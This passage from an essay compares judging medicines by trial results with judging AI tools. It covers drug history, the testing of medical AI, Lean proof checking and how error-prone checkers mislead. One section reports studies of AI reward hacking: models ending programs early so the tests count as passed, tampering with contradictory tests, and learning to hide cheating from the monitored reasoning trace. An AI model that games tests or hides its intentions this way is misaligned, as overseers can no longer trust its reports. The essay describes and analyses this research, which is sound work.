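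A treatment can also pass a trial by luck, which matters more if AI produces a great many candidates. Suppose a trial passes 80% of treatments that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If 100 out of 1,000 candidates work, about 80 good treatments and 22 useless ones will pass, so 78% of those that pass work. If only 10 out of 1,000 work, about 8 good treatments and 25 useless ones will pass, so only 24% of those that pass work. A second, independent trial of those that passed would raise the 24% to about 91%. A good explanation of a treatment could also raise our confidence, by giving us reason to think it was one of the better candidates to begin with, but the history of medicine gives reasons to be careful about how much.

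### Aspirin and lithium

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors prescribed it for pain and fever for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to both. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved headaches without knowing how.

People had been taking aspirin for about eighty years before researchers identified a rare harm. In the early 1980s, American studies linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous disease of the liver and brain, in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. The children were already ill when they took aspirin, so parents and doctors had little reason to blame it.

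Knowing how aspirin works made it more useful. Platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, need an enzyme for clotting that aspirin permanently disables. They can't replace the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough to reduce the risk of clots. The same enzyme also helps to protect the stomach, while a related one produces the prostaglandins involved in inflammation. Drug companies therefore developed painkillers that mainly block the related one. One of these, rofecoxib, caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older painkiller. But its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of events such as heart attacks and strokes. The increased risk became apparent only after 18 months of use.

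Lithium came into psychiatry through a mistake. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxin in the urine of manic patients caused their illness. While testing this idea, he injected guinea pigs with lithium urate, which he chose because it dissolves easily, and noticed that they became calm. The lithium may have just made them ill. Cade then gave lithium to ten manic patients and reported in 1949 that they had improved. Later controlled trials confirmed that lithium works, but researchers still disagree about how it steadies mood.

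Doctors can't explain why lithium works, but they understand how the body gets rid of it. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so a patient who suddenly eats much less salt, or takes certain drugs for high blood pressure, can build up a poisonous amount on the usual dose. The safe range is narrow, and doctors check it with blood tests. They can therefore predict an important way in which the treatment fails. Users of an AI tool might likewise benefit more from knowing what makes it fail than from a general account of how it works.

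### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists had a plausible explanation of how certain drugs would save lives. After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. According to *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators*, clinicians were optimistic that drugs for irregular heartbeats could prevent sudden deaths. But the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) points out that nobody knew whether the drugs prevented these deaths.

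The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began to enrol patients in June 1987. They had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers gave the drugs to all the patients to see who responded. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people. The 1,727 who responded then received either a drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. As Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* recounts, the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients on them were dying. The full report in 1991 gave these results after an average of ten months:

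| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Yet they had suppressed the extra beats in all the patients whom the researchers went on to compare. The first part of the explanation was correct, but the assumption that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths was wrong.

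Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, discuss what may have gone wrong. An electrical impulse can travel around a loop in the heart, often around a scar, and keep setting off new beats. Heart tissue needs time to recover after an impulse passes, so the impulse can keep circling only if the loop is longer than

wavelength = speed of the impulse × recovery time.

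If the impulse travels at 50 centimetres a second and the tissue needs a quarter of a second to recover, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, which is too long for the impulse to keep circling in a 10-centimetre loop. If a drug slows the impulse to 30 centimetres a second, the wavelength falls to 7.5 centimetres and the impulse can continue. Encainide and flecainide slow the impulse, so they might suppress the extra beats that start such a circuit while making the circuit more dangerous once it starts. Lane and Tinker also mention poor blood supply to the heart and a build-up of the drugs as possible causes.

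By this reasoning, a drug that lengthens the recovery time should help. Researchers tested one such drug, d-sotalol, on similar patients in another trial. They also stopped that trial early, because 5.0% of the patients on d-sotalol had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Longer recovery can itself trigger dangerous beats, although Lane and Tinker note that the evidence for irregular heartbeats as the cause of these deaths is open to challenge. The reasoning about wavelength may well be correct, but a drug affects the heart in several ways at once, and reasoning about one of them isn't enough to work out the overall effect.

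There had already been signs of danger in a much smaller trial. In 1980, Cowley and colleagues gave 48 patients with a suspected heart attack the drug lorcainide and 47 a placebo. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, nine patients on the drug had died by the sixth week, compared with one on placebo. Among the patients the researchers could still examine that week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe irregular heartbeats, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. Cowley and colleagues called the drug effective, but some of the patients with the worst heartbeats may have died before they could be counted. The researchers put the deaths down to chance and didn't publish the trial until 1993.

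### What randomization adds

Doctors who prescribed flecainide before 1989 could easily have missed the harm. A doctor with 24 patients like those in the trial would have seen about two deaths in ten months instead of one, and both would have looked like the result of the heart disease.

A treatment's record is harder to interpret than an X-ray program's. A biopsy or a later scan may show whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody can see what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't can mislead, because doctors may give it to those who are more ill, or to those strong enough to tolerate it. Random assignment deals with this problem because the two groups then differ at the start only by chance, even in ways nobody has thought of. Without knowing how the drug works, statisticians can calculate how large a difference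 chance is likely to produce.

In *Don't second guess a trial?*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad (2026) describes a drug combination for lymphoma that researchers first tried without a comparison group, although patients already had a treatment that often cured them. Researchers later tested the combination in a randomized trial, but stopped the trial because of side effects and deaths.

Randomized trials can miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. If none of 755 patients on a drug had a certain side effect, it could still occur in up to one in 250 patients, by the rule of three. A ten-month trial can't detect a harm that takes 18 months to appear, as rofecoxib's did.

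The trial's patients may also differ from others who might take the drug. After the arrhythmia trial, doctors avoided flecainide in almost everyone with a damaged or abnormally shaped heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that this goes well beyond the evidence, because the trial studied only people who had had a heart attack. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that most of these heart attacks were recent and that relatively few patients had had their blocked arteries reopened or bypassed.

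Knowing the mechanism can help here. If the drug is dangerous because impulses circle around scars, it should be less dangerous for people without scars. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites records of 390 patients, in two groups, whose irregular rhythms started in or near the upper chambers of the heart. Six-year survival did not differ significantly between the groups, and the review concludes that the trial's result doesn't apply to such patients. That conclusion is too strong, because the patients were few and were not assigned to the groups at random. The reasoning about scars also resembles the reasoning that misled cardiologists in the 1980s, but it is a good reason to run another trial and a reasonable guide for a doctor who has to decide before there is one.

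### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that scientists need two kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another. They need evidence of difference-making, for example that patients who take a drug live longer than comparable patients who don't, and evidence of a mechanism linking the drug to longer life. Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis.

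Cardiologists had a plausible mechanism for the arrhythmia drugs but no good evidence that the drugs affected survival. Under the thesis, they hadn't established their claim, so the trial isn't a counterexample. It does count against relying on a mechanism alone.

It is harder to say why good evidence that a treatment makes a difference shouldn't be enough, but a trial published by Leonard Leibovici in 2001 helps explain the appeal of the thesis that it isn't. In 2000, he randomly divided 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections into two groups, and someone said a prayer for one of the groups. The patients had all been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, at least four years before the prayer. Yet those in the prayed-for group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Few people would conclude that prayer changes the past. They reject the result because they can't see how any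 mechanism could have produced it.

A critic can explain this reaction without the thesis. We thought the effect extremely unlikely before the trial, so chance is still the better explanation afterwards. Similarly, when few of the candidate treatments that enter trials work, most of those that succeed may be useless. If many large trials kept finding the same effect, we would eventually have to take it seriously, even without a known mechanism.

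Demanding a mechanism before adopting a treatment can also lead to deaths. In 1846, 11.4% of mothers died in one of the two maternity clinics at Vienna's general hospital, compared with 2.8% in the other. Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that medical students came to the first clinic after dissecting corpses, and in 1847 he had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the first clinic's death rate was 1.3%. Many doctors still rejected his explanation because it didn't fit their theories of disease. They accepted it only after others had developed the germ theory. The fall in deaths was reason enough for them to start washing their hands, even if they didn't accept his explanation.

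Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, argues in *Exposing the Vanities* (2011) that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and that mechanisms can behave in paradoxical ways. He therefore accepts reasoning from mechanisms only under strict conditions. Defenders of the thesis reply that scientists don't have to know the details of a mechanism, only that there is one. They add that a trial can provide evidence that a mechanism exists by ruling out chance and bias as explanations for a difference in outcomes.

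This reply makes the thesis easier to accept but also much less demanding. Several good trials could then be enough for Tao's cancer treatment, even if nobody ever worked out what it does in the body. Rejecting the treatment because nobody understands it requires a stronger principle, which would also have ruled out aspirin and lithium for decades.

### London and Rudin on medical AI

The philosopher Alex John London applied this history to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors used aspirin for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium works. Since medicine's theories are so often incomplete or wrong, he thinks it is a mistake to prefer a less accurate program because people can explain it. In his view, researchers should carefully test a program's accuracy for the particular task and patients.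 Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism leads to a similar conclusion.

In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people often don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points system. Rudin says that for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, these models are often as accurate as opaque ones once developers have prepared the data well. In one of her examples, three rules about a person's age, sex and earlier offences predict rearrest about as well as a complicated commercial program. Interpretable models are harder to build for images, but she describes some.

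Rudin and London agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither wants doctors to trust an opaque model on the basis of a second program's explanation of it. They disagree mainly about how often interpretable models are less accurate, and how much interpretability is worth when they are.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case that is good evidence for Rudin's view. Researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a model made of readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home would have put them in serious danger. The researchers suspected that the network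 had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use it on patients.

As with the scanner's mark, more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem. A randomized trial of the program could have revealed it, but only by sending some of these patients home. In this case, reading the rules was much safer than running a trial. London could reply that the rules don't identify causes either, and that someone had to know enough about asthma to see that this rule was dangerous. A misleading rule about a less familiar disease might have looked reasonable.

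A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an opaque model is right in 95% of cases and an interpretable one in 94%. For 10,000 patients, the interpretable model makes 100 more mistakes. Now suppose there is a chance *q* that the opaque model relies on a hidden shortcut, which would add 1,000 mistakes at this hospital, and that doctors would have noticed and removed any such shortcut from the interpretable one. The interpretable model then makes fewer mistakes on average if

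1,000 × *q* > 100,

or if *q* is more than 10%. A hospital that has tested the opaque model thoroughly on its own patients can often be confident that *q* is lower than that. A hospital that has only the developer's figures usually can't. (Who has to answer for the mistakes is a further question, which comes up in the discussion of what correct answers do not provide.)

### How well developers test medical AI

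London's position depends on careful testing, but many products reach hospitals without much of it. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public summaries of 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed on the market. The summaries reported a study of clinical performance for 505 devices (56%). Only 12 of these studies were randomized. Developers may have done other studies that the summaries leave out, but a hospital that relies on the summaries wouldn't know about them.

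Performance often falls at new sites, as it did for the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues tested. Yu and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of 86 programs for reading medical images and found that 81% of the programs did at least somewhat worse on data from outside the place where their developers had trained them, and about a quarter did substantially worse. The software company Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the program when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC there was 0.63, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

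Breast cancer screening gives London's view better support. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening in which an AI program chose which X-rays needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. In results published in 2025, the AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

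Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some cancers would never have caused harm. The number detected, like the extra heartbeats, is only a proxy. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers found between screenings, which include those that screening had missed. According to results published in January 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI group did no worse, and it showed this without anyone having to explain how the program reads an X-ray.

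The trial tested one program in one country, together with the radiologists who used it. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied a different AI program among 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Radiologists using the program found about 18% more cancers than those working without AI. But the radiologists chose when to use it, so this comparison is less reliable than the Swedish one.

Before a hospital uses such a program, it can test the program on X-rays from its own past patients whose diagnoses it has since confirmed, without letting the results affect anyone's treatment. This would have exposed the program that looked for the scanner's mark, which would have made about 20 mistakes on 40 old X-rays from hospital B instead of the expected two. The asthma problem would still have gone unnoticed, because it would have appeared only once doctors acted on the predictions.

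## When each answer can be checked on its own

Testing a program on old X-rays shows a hospital how often the program is right, but not whether its next diagnosis will be correct. For some questions, people can check a new answer before they act on it. Suppose a tool reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm this, and the answer would be just as correct even if the tool had guessed it.

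A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a single answer without regard to how anyone found it, and it is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Once a sound checker accepts an answer, that answer is right, whatever the tool's record or mechanism. A tool that is usually wrong only makes the user wait longer, because it needs more attempts. So where there is a sound checker, people who say that results are enough are right, at least about correctness.

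### How Lean checks a proof

Few checkers are as simple as multiplication. The most powerful are proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs down to the basic rules of logic. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

For the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes the statement in Lean's language: for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* and *b* are both even, then *a* + *b* is even. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already defines a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*.

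The proof is that if *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*, then *a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which has the required form. The writer can leave small steps, such as regrouping the sum, to helper programs called tactics. These produce a complete proof in which every step applies a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem.

Finally, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of the complete proof follows the rules and that the last one gives the stated theorem. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's design treats the software that prepares proofs for the kernel as untrusted. A faulty tactic can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it. The same is true of an AI system that writes proofs.

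The same is true of a human mathematician. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his own proofs, and a team finished checking it in Lean in July 2022, as Lee (2026) recounts in *(auto)formalization, but why*. Such projects used to be very slow. According to Hales, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

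Being able to check each answer on its own helps mathematicians build on work by people they have never met. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which arises because no researcher can personally check every result.

### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal proof, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

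People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the writer accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

A Lean expert would spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the statement. This code includes definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases on the list. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions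 carefully, and thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing, because the theorem would be false if one were. It is weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra, since a list that is too long would still include every group.

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to verify that the statements match the papers.

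A proof also depends on its axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. Lean has a command that lists them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that users can accept. If the writer has left a gap, the list includes an extra axiom in place of the missing part. A writer can also add an unproved conjecture as an axiom, and then the proof establishes the theorem only if the conjecture is true.

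The same guide recommends different checks depending on who wrote the proof. For an honest writer who might make mistakes, the editor's tick marks beside a theorem are normally enough. The guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases of that kind, it recommends that users write the theorem's statement themselves and run a tool called comparator, which rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. So a proof's source affects how much checking it needs, though not whether the theorem is true.

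### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign, while a human reader can easily miss the error in a long, fluent text.

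Having some Lean code isn't enough to check a paper's main theorem, though. According to Xena, 290 of the release's theorems came with code, but in about 38 cases (13%) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

For the other 250 or so theorems, a reader who has confirmed that the Lean statement is right and that the proof passes doesn't need to know anything about the model. In mid-November people had not yet made these checks systematically, although the Xena blogger had no reason to expect failures.

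For the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, readers must either check the written proofs or rely on the model's record. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three of the 400 were withdrawn, which is less than 1%, but that counts only the errors people found within a day. The proofs that passed in Lean are limited evidence about the rest, since sound arguments may have been easier to translate into Lean.

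Even when a theorem passes Lean's check, the written proof that comes with it may be faulty. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" when a force acts on the fluid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a different one that works.

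This is a good objection to treating Lean's check as a review of the written text, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem if the Lean statement is right. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. They may be right, but a mathematician can still compare one statement with its translation. Whether the written argument works matters most to someone who hopes to learn from it.

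### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that you can start from any positive whole number and eventually reach 1 if you halve the number whenever it is even, and multiply it by three and add one whenever it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because a bug left one part of a certain kind of definition unchecked. Someone could have used the same bug to prove anything. According to de Moura, the Lean team had a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

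Careful users also run a proof through a second, independently written checker. Kumar's proof passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main such checker, because that version had an unrelated bug. A few days later, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Soon afterwards, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found.

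Independent checkers are therefore worth having. But as with several versions of the same program, we can't multiply their failure rates to find the chance that they all fail, especially when someone deliberately looks for a proof that exploits a bug in each, as Kumar's proof did.

Researchers have since proved that one checker works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that AI wrote under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. It comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. The official kernel checked this proof, but this apparent circularity could let a false theorem through only if a bug in the official kernel had also hidden a mistake in con-leche, which is much less likely than a single bug. A fault in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program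 could still cause errors, so Lean also includes a version in another programming language.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians rechecked it with con-leche. Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. People who can't inspect the checkers still have to trust those who can. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) calls accepting a Lean-checked result "basically an appeal to authority".

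### When the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers are much less strict than Lean. A programmer runs some tests, an editor reads a draft, or a second AI model grades the answer of the first. Let *a* be the share of a tool's answers that are right. Suppose the checker accepts all of these and also a share *f* of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

*a* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

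| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts (*f*) | Accepted answers that are right, if *a* = 60% | Accepted answers that are right, if *a* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 5% | 97% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 2% |

The source of an answer is irrelevant only in the top row, where *a* cancels out of the formula. If a tool is right only 1% of the time, a checker that catches 95% of mistakes still passes about five wrong answers for every right one. For the same reason, when few candidate treatments work, most of those that pass a trial may be useless. The user therefore still needs to know how good the tool is at this kind of question, even though the checker was supposed to make that unnecessary.

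Real checkers also reject some right answers. If a checker accepts only a share *r* of them, *a* in the formula becomes *ar* in both places where it stands for accepted right answers:

*ar* ÷ (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

With *a* = 60%, *f* = 5% and *r* = 50%, an accepted answer is right 94% of the time instead of 97%. Tests that reject correct answers are a real problem in software. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark on which AI models fix problems in real programs. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59% of them would reject some correct solutions.

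### Searching for answers that pass

People often have a tool try again until an answer passes. Suppose an office has 100 programming problems. The tool is right 60% of the time on 50 of them and can't solve the other 50. The tests accept 5% of wrong programs. If the tool tries each problem once, about 31 programs pass on the easier problems, and 30 of those are correct. Two or three wrong programs pass on the harder problems, so about 90% of all accepted programs are correct.

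If the office instead lets the tool keep trying until every problem has a program that passes, it gets 100 accepted programs, of which only about 48 are correct. The tool and the tests are the same, but the tool makes far more attempts at the problems it can't solve, and each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

A search can also increase *f* itself. Tests run a program on selected inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so a program that stores the expected outputs passes them all. Programmers rarely write such a program by accident, so *f* may be low for their honest mistakes. But a search that rewards passing the tests will favour such a program if it is easier to find than a real solution.

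Training is a search of this kind. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks with automatic tests. The model learned to make programs quit before all the tests had run, in a way that the testing software counted as success. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used *ImpossibleBench* to look for similar behaviour in finished models. They changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions or tampering with the tests. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

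Even tests that nobody has rigged let through wrong code. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified and ran all of the tests written by the programs' own developers, and 7.8% of the solutions failed. In March 2026 the research organization METR reported that maintainers of three of these programs would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed. Some of these rejections were for untidy code, so half overestimates the share of solutions that were wrong.

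A proof about a program can cover inputs that no test includes. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean. The translation passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. "Correct" here means that the program meets a written specification, so a proof can again establish the wrong theorem. For example, if the specification required only that decompressing a file restore the original, a program that didn't compress anything would also meet it.

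### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers who train a model on problems with known answers can reward it for a correct final answer (outcome rewards) or for correct steps (process rewards). Suppose a pupil cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is correct. Cancelling the 3s in 13/39 the same way gives 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3. Outcome rewards would reinforce the pupil's method whenever it happened to give the right answer, while process rewards would not, because cancelling digits is an invalid step.

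In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using school maths problems. Both gave similar numbers of right answers, but feedback on the steps clearly improved the reasoning. With their best methods, 3.4% of solutions with right answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best system.

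In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train a model that grades solutions. Given many attempts at each of the harder problems in a test set, the model picked an attempt with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained only on final answers.

Despite these results, developers trained the first well-known reasoning models largely with outcome rewards. DeepSeek explained why in its report on DeepSeek-R1 (2025). Steps are hard to define and expensive to have people grade, and using a model as the grader is risky because the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. By contrast, software can compare a final answer with the known one at almost no cost.

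But many problems in advanced mathematics ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to train a model on them. The researchers first trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, ½ or 1. The verifier could earn a reward for the right score while inventing faults, so they trained it with another model that judged whether the faults were real. They then used the verifier to train a model to write proofs, rewarding it both for good proofs and for grading its own proofs accurately. With many attempts and checks per problem, this model scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

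A verifier of this kind still makes mistakes, which matter more on harder problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Its verifier, which reads ordinary mathematical prose, accepted 212 solutions. Human experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 solved the problem Erdős had meant.

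If the verifier accepted every correct solution, these figures imply that it also accepted about 23% of the wrong ones (*f*). At the same rate, on problems that the agent gets right 60% of the time, about 87% of the accepted answers would be correct. On the Erdős problems, about 32% of the accepted answers were correct, mainly because so few of the agent's solutions were correct.

Rewarding good steps also doesn't ensure that a reasoning trace is faithful. When Baker and colleagues penalized a model for traces that revealed an intention to cheat, the model eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it.

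### Missing, late and expensive checks

Many questions have no checker. Nobody can write a rule that decides whether a historian has judged a war's causes well or whether a company should enter a new market. People can review such answers, but they may make the same mistakes as the tool.

In other cases, the check comes too late. People can check a forecast of a hurricane's path after the storm has passed, but by then they have already had to decide whether to leave. A late check still adds to the tool's record, which helps people judge the next forecast. Late checks help less with decisions people rarely face, and some harms may take years to appear, such as those a clinical trial is too short to detect.

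Checks also cost time. Suppose that doing a task by hand takes time *d*, that checking the tool's answer takes time *c*, and that the user does the task by hand whenever the answer is wrong. If the tool itself takes no time, the average is *c* + (1 − *a*)*d*, which is less than *d* only if

*c* < *a* × *d*.

If a clerk needs 60 seconds to type in an invoice and 10 seconds to check one, a program that is right 97% of the time cuts the average to about 12 seconds, including the time spent retyping the wrong ones. If a lawyer needs an hour to write a memo and 50 minutes to check one, a tool that is right 60% of the time raises the average to 74 minutes, because the lawyer has to check every memo and rewrite 40% of them.

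Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding it. According to de Moura, con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. But AI-written proofs are getting very long. When Anthropic asked Xena's blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he couldn't check the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. One recent project exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running independent checkers doesn't work at that size.

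Some mathematicians now want AI to translate all known mathematics into Lean. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the aim but warn that a badly done effort would probably cause lasting damage. Later proofs would build on the effort's definitions, and people who know both the mathematics and Lean have to read those definitions. A user who can't check every answer can check a random sample, but then has to judge the remaining answers by the tool's record.

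## What correct answers do not provide

Suppose people have checked enough of a tool's answers, on the right kinds of cases, to establish that it is reliable and will stay so. They might still want to know how it works or why a particular answer is right. In the *Meno*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato discussed what they would gain by knowing.

### The road to Larissa

Socrates imagines two guides to the Greek city of Larissa, one who knows the road and one who has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about the way. Both get their companions there, so Meno wonders why people value knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless somebody tied them down. A true opinion is as useful as knowledge while it lasts, but people tend to lose it unless they have worked out why it is true. A guide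 who has only an opinion might abandon it when the road seems to bend the wrong way.

In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski used Meno's question, why knowledge is worth more than true belief, to argue against reliabilism. She argued that a reliable process does not make a true belief any better, just as a reliable machine does not make a good cup of espresso taste any better. If knowledge were simply true belief from a reliable process, it would be hard to say why it is worth more than true belief. Someone who already has the right answer from an AI model could likewise say that the model's reliability does not make the answer any better.

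Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson argued in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009) that a reliable source makes future true beliefs more likely. Suppose two drivers have each just taken the correct turn by following a navigation system. One system is right 95% of the time, and the other guesses between two roads. If three more forks lie ahead, the first driver has an 86% chance of getting all of them right (0.95³), and the second has 12.5% (0.5³).

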